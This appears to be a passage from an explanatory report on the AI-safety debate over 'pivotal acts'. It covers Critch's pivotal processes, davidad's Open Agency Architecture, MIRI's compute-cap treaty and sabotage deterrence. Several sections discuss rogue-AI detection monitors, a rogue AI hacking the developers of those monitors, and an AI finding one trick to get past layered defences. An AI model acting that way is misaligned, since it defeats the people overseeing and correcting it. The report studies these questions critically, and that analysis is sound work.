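Another commenter disputed the assumption that acting alone is easier. The commenter argued that governments would treat a laboratory that had melted the GPUs as an enemy and rebuild their chip factories, so its AI would have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. The laboratory would then have to govern, or persuade existing governments to follow its programme. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than the fully Friendly AI that pivotal acts were supposed to let people postpone.

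The reply suggested AI-generated propaganda that would keep governments from becoming hostile, or microscopic machines that would destroy GPUs indefinitely and be very hard to eradicate. These were only examples of the range of possibilities. The commenter answered that propaganda on this scale would amount to taking over the world's governments, and that engineers would find ways around the machines.

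The commenter allowed that MIRI might have had a better plan that it considered too dangerous to publish but, as an outsider, also had to allow for the chance that MIRI was deluding itself. If the only unilateral acts that work require a laboratory to rule the world, the laboratory needs enormous political skill as well as a brilliant AI, and the advantage in ease that Wentworth claims becomes much smaller.

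#### Positions in between

The two disputes are partly separate. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that even if regulation is very unlikely to work, preparing for a pivotal act might still make enemies and weaken cooperation. The commenter also noticed that people on both sides tended to consider everyone else's plan less feasible than their own, even when they all agreed that the problem was nearly impossible to solve.

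This commenter suggested learning more by campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research. The campaigners would either find methods that also applied to AI or run into obstacles and learn what didn't work. Failure would do less harm than a clumsy attempt to regulate AI, which might turn the industry hostile and lead one political party to oppose AI regulation because the other supported it. The commenter vaguely remembered that specialists in biological risk had not made such a ban a priority, and thought the two groups should discuss it seriously. The campaign would have at least roughly tested one of the main assumptions on both sides.

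A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum treated the choice as a matter of degree, since having less technical ability means needing more political ability, and vice versa. Somebody who could build an aligned AI of godlike power in a basement would need no political support, while a ruler who had already taken over the world would need no special technology. Neither case is realistic, so any workable strategy needs some of both.

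Like MIRI's 2017 strategy, this way of thinking favours giving an AI only the abilities its job needs. It also gives people a reason to prepare for sudden changes in political opinion. The reader thought a shock like the pandemic can change politicians' priorities without making them smarter. A group that had already met the right officials and drafted workable rules could then get those rules adopted much faster.

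Critch welcomed the idea, and said he had considered writing about the trade-off between acting alone to do the most good and respecting other people's boundaries and consent. In another forum comment, he wrote that disasters involving AI-powered hacking or propaganda were becoming easy for anyone to imagine. He therefore encouraged people who saw "no hope" of convincing some group to check again as the technology became more frightening, before they turned to invasive acts.

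Another reader thought Critch should not have agreed that the remaining projects would probably cause extinction. The reader argued that a safe AI could help people withstand an attack, for instance by producing vaccines against a new virus. It could also threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm large numbers of people, which would break far fewer norms than shutting them all down in advance. The reader later conceded that the careful project might lose its lead to others that devoted less to safety.

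### A race driven by the winner's power

In *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, the forum user yefreitor modeled the worry about racing as a small mathematical game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate, which brings a probability *p* of existential catastrophe. Each values catastrophe at −1, the status quo at 0, and building the first friendly AI at *u*₁. Each values the other's success at *u*₂, which is less than *u*₁ but still better than catastrophe. If both accelerate, each is equally likely to win.

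In one version, the first friendly AI immediately gives its owner control over all other AI development. The world then faces the risk *p* only once, even when both developers race. In the other version, the winner can't stop the loser, so the world faces the risk twice and survives only if both AIs are safe.

A developer whose rival is already racing can expect (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p* in both versions if it holds back. If it joins in and the winner can stop the loser, the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂ replaces *u*₂ in that expression, and the danger doesn't increase. Joining is therefore better, however little the developer cares about winning. If the winner can't stop the loser, joining adds another chance of catastrophe, so the developer has a reason to stay out.

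The table gives developer A's expected value when *p* = 0.6, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0.5, numbers the present author chose as an example.

| Developer A | Developer B | If the winner can stop the loser | If the winner can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Holds back | Races | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Races | Races | −0.3 | −0.72 |

If neither developer can stop the other, A does better by holding back no matter what B does. If the winner can stop the loser, A still prefers to hold back when B does, but prefers to race when B races. With these numbers, A will race if it thinks the chance of B racing is more than two-thirds. Two developers who both most prefer the status quo could therefore race because neither trusts the other.

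If both were going to race anyway, a pivotal act would help by cutting the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 60%. So all the harm in this model comes from how the prospect of such an act changes people's choices. Critch accused Wentworth of leaving out this effect.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. With *p* = 0.3, racing against a developer who holds back has a payoff of 0.4, so at least one of them will race in either version. yefreitor also warns that Mathematica, a computer algebra program, did the routine calculations and that nobody checked the results carefully. The payoffs used here are simple enough to check by hand, and they follow from the assumptions. A more serious limitation is that *u*₂ is the same in both versions, as if losing were no worse when the winner then takes control of the loser's work.

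### What happens when losing gets worse

This report examines that omission with an example of its own. Two laboratories each choose to be careful or hasty. The resulting AI is safe with probability 0.9 if both are careful, and 0.7 otherwise. They are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, but a hasty laboratory beats a careful one 90% of the time. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0.

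Suppose first that the loser of a safe race keeps its business and shares in the benefits, so that losing is worth 0.9. If both laboratories take care, each can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855. A laboratory that rushes instead will probably win, but it makes a disaster more likely, so it can expect only 0.7 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.693. Now suppose the winner has announced that it will shut the loser down, so that losing is worth only 0.2.

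| Laboratory A | Laboratory B | A's expected value if losing is worth 0.9 | A's expected value if losing is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Care | 0.855 | 0.54 |
| Haste | Care | 0.693 | 0.644 |
| Care | Haste | 0.637 | 0.196 |
| Haste | Haste | 0.665 | 0.42 |

In the friendlier case, mutual care is stable because neither laboratory gains by switching to haste alone. Mutual haste is also stable, since a laboratory that slows down alone gets 0.637 instead of 0.665. But a laboratory should take care if it thinks there is even a 15% chance that its rival will.

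Under the threat of shutdown, a laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.644 instead of 0.54 if the rival is careful, and 0.42 instead of 0.196 if the rival hurries. Both laboratories therefore hurry and get 0.42 each, when they could have had 0.54 each by both being careful. The chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 30% before anyone has carried out a shutdown.

As losing becomes worth less, a laboratory needs to be more confident that its rival will take care before it should take care itself. If losing is worth 0.6, it should be at least 70% sure, and below about 0.47 mutual care is no longer stable. A rumoured or half-serious plan could therefore do some of the damage that Critch fears. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the threat would have an effect like raising the enmity between teams from 0.1 to 0.8.

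The game leaves out the reason for planning a pivotal act. In the friendlier case, the loser stays in business and might later build an unsafe AI. If both laboratories take care but the loser later causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, humanity's chance of survival is 0.9 × (1 − *r*). In the hostile case it is 0.7, assuming that the shutdown always works and removes all later danger. The two are equal when *r* is about 22%. Someone who thinks *r* is higher could accept all of Critch's predictions about racing and still prefer the plan, as Wentworth does.

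It also leaves out governments, other laboratories, and any chance to watch a rival and respond. Any of these could change the result in either direction. A laboratory that saw its rival cutting corners might report it to a regulator, or might cut corners too. The winner could also soften the threat by promising the loser a large share of the benefits, but a laboratory that expects its rival to destroy its computers would have little reason to believe the promise.

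## Reaching the same result through many actors

Critch objected to planning a forcible shutdown, but he still thought humanity needed to change course. In June 2022, he argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the mistake was to expect the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system. He distinguished three ideas:

- A pivotal outcome is a change in the world that puts humanity on a safer path, however it comes about.
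- In a pivotal act, one actor brings about the whole outcome.
- In a pivotal process, many institutions each bring about part of it.

Critch's example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets, becomes much harder to break into. A network of emitters is also ready to destroy any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI, using the non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses he had earlier suggested for emergencies. If one laboratory built all this and imposed it on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If some companies designed the emitters, several governments installed them at home and others secured their networks, the same system would come from a pivotal process. Critch asked readers to assume the system would make humanity safe, because he only wanted to show that there are two ways to get it.

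### Why Critch prefers a process

Critch thinks a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece rather than everywhere at once. For example, a country whose emitters misfired could warn its neighbours before they installed the same design.

He also expects a process to be easier, because it avoids the alarm among rivals and the adversarial recruiting he had already warned about. He warns chief executives that an engineer willing to invade other companies for the greater good might walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their own company.

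Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, but concludes that nobody should advocate getting the whole result from one source, because any source strong enough to produce it would be dangerous. He admits that a process involving many actors would have to overcome many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will solve them.

One reader thought the builders' preference would hardly matter, because a laboratory with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would persuade its owners to act alone or not to, whichever was better. Another reader answered that a process involving many actors could finish before such an AGI existed, and could ensure that nobody built AGI until researchers had solved alignment. The first reader agreed that this was possible, but thought a crash programme to solve the technical problem was much more likely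 to succeed.

### Where the force is

Yudkowsky replied to Critch with hostile questions. He asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He asked sarcastically whether it would limit civilian casualties by using drones to kill the political leaders who objected. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote, adding that nobody could judge whether Critch had a gentler plan until Critch gave a more specific one.

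The word "dictatorship" is unfair, since Critch had described several states and companies sharing the work. But in his post he does not explain the monitoring or what would happen to a country that refused. Some parts of his example would need much more force than others.

| Part of the system | What has to happen | Who might face coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Secure networks and devices | Owners and manufacturers replace weak software and hardware | Few people, mainly firms that break product standards |
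| Monitoring | Inspectors or automated systems check what computers are running | Owners who want to keep their work private |
| Emitters at home | A government destroys suspect hardware in its own territory | The owners of that hardware |
| Emitters aimed abroad | Some countries destroy hardware in another | A country that may never have agreed to the system |

Securing the internet would be useful even if nobody ever built an emitter. The other parts depend on recognising a rogue AI, and a commenter called anonymousaisafety, whose career was in hardware and software systems, doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described a definite kind of behaviour. The commenter also believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still relied on chemical explosives, which would make each emitter something like a missile with a small warhead. It is also unclear what a system in the United States would do if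 it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

Yudkowsky had implied that securing the internet might take superhuman AI, but anonymousaisafety disagreed and sketched a monitoring system that would be hard to hack. Its outer computers would read suspicious traffic and could send only encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central machine with no connection to the wider network. They would also signal that machine 100 times a second so that it could detect if one failed. A person would review every alert before anything fired.

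Even this design would depend on an accurate test for rogue AI. If it checked 10,000 large computing sites every hour and one check in a million was wrongly positive, it would raise about 88 false alarms a year. A less sensitive test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. Another commenter added that the test would need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and that a rogue AI could hack the developers who wrote the updates.

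#### Whether lawful authority changes the act

Spreading the force among lawful bodies lowers some risks, since no single group can turn the whole system on its enemies. It can also change the moral character of the act, much as most people see a moral difference between a police raid and a burglary by someone who means well. If a government destroys someone's computers under a published law, the owner may have voted on that law, can challenge the decision in court and may receive compensation. If a laboratory destroys them with microscopic machines, the owner has none of these protections.

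Whether force is legitimate, however, depends on the law and not on the number of actors. Ten companies that secretly agreed to wreck an eleventh company's data centre would be carrying out a distributed plan, but they would have no more right to do it than one company would. A parliament that ordered the destruction of a dangerous system inside its own borders would be a single institution acting lawfully. Critch's definitions are based on the number of actors, so they don't exactly match what makes force legitimate.

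Lawful authority also tends to end at a country's borders. If forty countries run the system and a forty-first refuses to join, the forty-first country's citizens have had no say in the rules. Agreement among the forty makes abuse less likely, but a pulse they fire into the forty-first country coerces its people much as one fired by a laboratory would. The forty might claim self-defence against an AI that was about to escape, but could hardly do so against a data centre whose owner had only turned away an inspector. Yudkowsky's challenge is strongest here, because a system that must cover the whole world has to either use force against the countries that hold out or wait for every country to agree, an option he called unworkable in 2008.

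### The case for keeping both options open

Rob Bensinger, who then worked for MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts hard to discuss. He expected that something local and discrete would be necessary. He worried that plans with many layers and participants would hide the step that was supposed to save the world, making their flaws harder to find. He also worried that committees would delay good projects until it was too late.

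Bensinger distinguished between making a project less likely to cause harm itself and making the world safer overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk of harm from a faulty test, but in his view the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra checks might stop a careful AI project from destroying the world itself but let a careless rival get there first. He supported slowing the whole field down, but not slowing the most careful project while it was aligning and deploying its AGI.

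As a milder alternative to melting GPUs, he suggested using AGI to upload the best available thinkers and run thousands of very fast copies. The copies could monitor AGI projects worldwide and intervene against particular dangers without destroying property on a massive scale. This proposal adds policing to Yudkowsky's uploading example, so it would coerce some people, though far fewer than destroying every GPU would.

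A critic in the thread put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for processes, assuming that something saves the future. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's approach seriously while saying how unlikely it thought that approach was to be the solution. He argued that for someone who sees even a 10% chance that an act will be necessary, stigmatising the idea means giving up in those cases.

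Another reader wanted both sides to compare specific outcomes. If nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, it is clear why the world is safe from one. The reader knew of no process with an equally concrete result.

### The objection to heroic thinking

Some critics think the concept itself is misleading, no matter who would perform the act. One commenter on Raemon's June 2022 LessWrong post wanted to drop the term because it encourages heroics, and also objected that it divides a continuous range of actions into pivotal ones and all the rest.

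The commenter called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. Inventing a definite story about microscopic machines is more appealing than the messy work of reducing the danger from AI, but the commenter thought that carrying out the story would be harder. The commenter also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

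The alternative resembles the way engineers make a nuclear power plant safe. They work on a large share of the points where an accident could start or spread, and add layers of defence so that one failure doesn't lead to the next, rather than relying on one strong measure. Heroism can still matter. Firefighters might save a plant with emergency cooling, and an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down properly. But the commenter claimed that most of a plant's safety comes from other kinds of work.

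For AI, this would mean finding and strengthening forces that can push developers in a safe direction, such as profit, professional culture or useful theory. The commenter thought companies would probably care more about parts of alignment as systems grew more powerful, because aligned systems would perform better, but did not claim that this would be enough.

Bensinger replied that a general rule against heroics doesn't help people recognize an exception, and that they will die if they rely on it too heavily when they face one. He gave little weight to the lack of past examples because AGI is new and its effects will depend on how it works, not on how earlier events turned out. He also thought heroic plans seem harder partly because they are concrete enough for people to see the difficulties, whereas the difficulties of steady improvement go unnoticed when the hope for it is vague.

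His logic is sound, but it doesn't show that AGI is an exception. That would require a sudden jump in capability and a first dangerous AI that nobody else can resist, and Christiano disputes both premises. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because a reactor doesn't search for gaps in its defences. If five independent layers each stop 90% of failures, only one failure in 100,000 gets through them all. But a clever AI that found one trick that worked on every layer could make the five little better than one. Safety in small steps is therefore more promising against accidents and weak systems than against an AI that is trying to escape.

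Raemon took a position between the two, suggesting that people who dislike the concept should stop using it but should not weaken its definition, because many vague plans would not end the danger even if somebody carried out all of them. The commenter agreed that it was worth asking what safe outcome a plan leads to, but still rejected the assumption that small changes generally don't add up.

### A detailed proposal

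The most detailed proposal for a pivotal process came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. In December 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, described a system meant to "ethically end the acute risk period". The name comes from the researcher Eric Drexler's work on "open agencies", and *Open Agency Architecture*, a LessWrong index page, credits both men with the proposal. It would work more like an international organisation than like a single mind:

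1. Scientists and AI assistants write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, from quantum chemistry upwards, which people can review.
2. Governments or other stakeholders state in the same formal language which catastrophes the system must avoid and which limited jobs it should do.
3. A powerful AI in a sealed computer looks for a plan. A separate program must prove that the plan keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low in every version of the model, since nobody will know which version is exactly right.
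4. A bargaining procedure chooses among the plans, and the stakeholders decide whether to use the chosen one.
5. The system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down, so people can change course.

The stakeholders would not have to write down everything they value. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report davidad's comparison that protecting people's hearing requires no theory of music, only keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Many of the rules would forbid the AI to cross boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. davidad expected such rules to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

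The design also limits the AI's reasons to seek power. An AI that maximises its probability of success can always raise it slightly by taking more control. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad therefore caps the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, and penalises plans that would make the world very different from how it would have been without powerful AI.

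#### How far it answers Yudkowsky

davidad's proposal is much more specific than the immune system idea about who decides. He cites Critch's post and agrees that a pivotal process needs dangerous capabilities. He wants governments to negotiate its objectives internationally without forming a world government. To stop anyone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, he proposes worldwide limits on computing power and the monitoring to enforce them. Dangerous AI seems to need a lot of hardware, which governments could control as they control very dangerous substances.

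The plan is less specific about what the AI would do with its power. Kolly and Segerie say the stakeholders would choose, and give "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" as examples. A coalition could therefore vote for something like the machines in Yudkowsky's example. The vote and the proof would make using them more legitimate and perhaps less likely to go wrong, but would not make it gentle. The plan also doesn't specify what would happen to a country that exceeded the computing limits.

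Kolly and Segerie also leave open whether the stakeholders should include countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each should have. In *Threat Model*, davidad's test of a good strategy is that a coalition powerful enough to carry it out should strongly prefer it to the alternatives. This is a realistic condition for getting a plan adopted, but people outside the coalition could still end up worse off. His later list sets a higher standard, which is to come as close as possible to a fair improvement for every citizen.

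The bargaining rule he suggested compares each deal with what people could expect if a lottery made one of them dictator. A commenter pointed out that this gives enormous influence to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose there are 1,000 people, including one fanatic who would have the AI torture everyone else. Each of the others values a good outcome at 1 and torture at −1,000,000. Their expected value from the lottery is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about −999. Any deal better than that counts as an improvement, so they could end up accepting a terrible one.

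### What became of the plan

Under the roadmap Kolly and Segerie published, the AI laboratories would commit to the plan by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would build it by 2029. davidad later directed a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. In March 2024, he added a note to his original post calling it largely outdated, though he still considered the new programme an open agency architecture.

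*Davidad's Bold Plan* had two authors, one of whom later reviewed the plan's progress. This reviewer still thought it was the only plan for a true pivotal act that could be somewhat democratic, but concluded that it was "probably not going to happen in time". International coordination was an even bigger obstacle than expected, and nobody had published even a toy version in a video game. A second reviewer doubted that anyone could use the method to build and run a robot factory with a proof of its safety, which they considered about the least a useful AI should be able to do.

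AI progress elsewhere then overtook parts of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations. ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because general models seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The original plan had also relied on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that events have falsified this hypothesis.

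davidad has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, wrote that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. It still funds research on how groups can bargain over acceptable risks, but its main work is on tools that let AI agents write software with mathematical proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. It has moved towards the part of Critch's immune system that coerces almost nobody, a more secure internet.

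## From an act by AI to a ban by governments

davidad's plan still depended on a powerful AI to protect people from other AIs. Yudkowsky was already losing hope that anyone could build one safely. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". A year later he asked governments to stop the AI projects themselves.

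### The article in *Time*

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article on 29 March, he noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

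Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of each chip. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the countries inside it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

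Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky replied two days later that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he blamed both world wars on countries being unclear about what would make them fight.

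When critics accused him of advocating violence, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force even when the law is a bad one. He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking a country that has not signed. The airstrike shows that states sometimes use force in this way, but it does not show that they have the authority to, since the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

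The threat of force also made the plan conceivable to him. He still thought a treaty needing every country's consent could never work, but a coalition willing to bomb the holdouts needs only the most powerful countries to join.

Even so, he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. He called it a last resort that humanity probably didn't have, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. His estimate of what governments would do had therefore hardly changed since *AGI Ruin*. He was now asking for a ban by governments instead of a pivotal act by AI, but he thought both were unlikely.

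### Why MIRI stopped counting on an AI

MIRI made the same change as an institution. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical alignment research, and that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It called this the most viable path, although it did not expect persuading them to be easy.

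MIRI gives its reasons in *The Problem*. It now holds that nobody can use anything like current methods to build the aligned AI that a pivotal act needs, and that nobody can safely use a superintelligence with the wrong goals for any complex real-world job.

MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help. Its leaders would have to identify the few people able to recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal, among many with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. They would then have to let those few reject every proposal, perhaps for years. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

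In September 2025, MIRI concluded that even if all AI development were banned except for one trusted international project under tight controls, by far the most likely result was still that everyone dies. This is a sharp break with the 2017 strategy, in which the best hope was a careful group with a lead over its rivals.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, took this case to the public in the same month. MIRI (2025) reports that it reached seventh on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website, members of both houses of Congress asked Yudkowsky and Soares what legislation would help. They replied that they were not policy experts and passed the question to MIRI's technical governance team.

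### How the halt would work

In November 2025, that team published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft describes in much more detail how countries that don't trust each other could check on each other.

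The United States and China would start the coalition and form its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The central rule limits the computing that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

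- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval and works under monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could still use existing models, though, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

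To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

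A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. At half that speed on average, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP but four years to reach 10²⁴. Fifty hidden groups of 16 could reach 10²⁴ in a month if they worked together without losing time, which is why MIRI has also studied how to catch illicit training spread across many sites.

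Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips and would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips so that owners could use the chips more freely. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lead author Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

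#### The ban on research

The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues don't like it, but they cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP models with 10²² FLOP, without needing anyone's permission. In December 2025, an analysis from MIRI's own team suggested that the computing needed to catch up with existing models might fall by a factor of 60 each year, in which case the same developer would need less than 14 months.

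Either figure means limits on chips cannot hold for decades if algorithms keep improving. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limits until it was inspecting home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Detecting one person working alone with a notebook would be much harder.

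#### Countries that refuse

The coalition would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines against countries that stay out, then add sanctions. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" that work. MIRI's *Summary* explains that, under the draft's first article, a signatory need not enforce the ban on outsiders itself, but must assist reasonable measures to do so, or at least not impede them.

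This language is gentler than Yudkowsky's in 2023. He had complained to Critch that plans sound less frightening when they are vague, and that applies here too, because readers have to work out that disrupting a project in a country that has ignored sanctions could mean bombing it.

The halt would end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need to prevent misuse and keep the technology from spreading. A single, globally monitored project could then proceed carefully.

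### Whether the treaty is a pivotal act

Under the strict definition, signing the treaty would not be enough to count as a pivotal act. A ban that collapsed after ten years with alignment still unsolved might make no difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One option they discuss is making people smarter so they can solve alignment, an idea already on Arbital's list of potentially pivotal acts. The treaty would give such efforts time, as would the monitoring world government that Arbital calls borderline.

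How much the treaty would improve the odds depends on how long it lasts. Suppose researchers need thirty years. If the treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 40% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance is 1%, it has a 74% chance, and could well be pivotal provided the researchers succeed.

If a pivotal act loosely means stopping all rival projects, a treaty that did this would immediately count as one. Critch would call it a pivotal process, because many governments would carry it out. But the number of people involved is not the only difference between such a treaty and "burn all GPUs".

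| | "Burn all GPUs" | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The group that controls the AI | The United States and China at first, then any states they admit to the council |
| By what authority | Its own judgement | Treaty law over members, but no agreed authority over outsiders |
| What force it uses | Machines that destroy property in every country | Inspections and sanctions, then possibly attacks on particular sites |
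| Whether people can reverse it | Only if the group can call off the machines and chooses to | Members can change the limits, lift the ban or leave |

The treaty is easier to defend on all four points. It also doesn't require anyone to align a powerful AI first. Still, two governments would make most of the important decisions for the whole world, and billions of people would have no vote in either country.

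The treaty is also weaker because it is reversible. Suppose a member keeps 100,000 H100s in a monitored facility, then expels the inspectors. On the same assumptions about speed, it would pass the upper limit on training in under six hours. A model of that size would not be a superintelligence, but the country could keep training, and the other members would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They left both in place so that people could keep using the AI they already have.

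### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Another proposal relies on states to restrain each other without a treaty. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers will sabotage a rival's AI project before it can give that rival dominance over them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the current situation.

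A state worried about a rival's AI project would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as quietly corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments spell out these steps in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing economically in the ordinary way.

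Each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far and would act on its own authority. The threatened force resembles what Yudkowsky wanted to use against holdouts, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any one country from seizing control through AI, and would allow development that stops short of that. MIRI wants development to stop because it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its owners.

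In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance team examined four possible futures, one of which it called Threat of Sabotage. The team judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but the one where countries build the means to halt AI and then use them.

The threat of sabotage deters a government more easily if the government thinks winning the race is dangerous. Suppose it values winning at 10, staying out at 0 and having its project wrecked at −2. It will race unless it thinks sabotage has more than an 83% chance of succeeding. Few spies could promise that against a hidden project, and a rival a few months ahead might finish before anyone noticed. But if the government comes to believe that winning is as likely to destroy it as to benefit it, and values destruction at −10, winning is worth 0 on average, and even a slight chance of sabotage is enough to deter it.

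This plan would therefore depend mostly on belief in the danger, as the treaty would. A defender of deterrence can say that it offers some protection before that belief spreads, since nobody has to sign anything. It might also lead to a treaty, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in and prove that its project is harmless. The risk is that a government will mistake a rival's ordinary data centre for a dangerous AI project and start a war over it.

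### Objections to the halt

Many objections to the treaty depend on how large the risk is. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter wrote that nearly everyone would consider Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, but everyone would support them if it were 50% or more. The commenter wanted to be convinced that the risk was that high, because a ban would also deprive people of AI's benefits, possibly including longer lives. Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk is already far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry.

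This is a good argument for inspections and limits on training, but a weaker one for bombing a nuclear power's data centre, because one data centre poses much less risk than the whole field. If a strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, it causes 50 million deaths on average. The strike looks justified if the data centre has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, an average of 800 million deaths, but not if the chance is 0.1%, an average of 8 million. The allies would have to know which case they were in, and Yudkowsky himself says nobody can calculate where the dangerous thresholds are.

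A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes of this kind. The reader thought this was a reason to take the community's own warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously. Naive utilitarianism means accepting extreme measures because a calculation seems to favour them.

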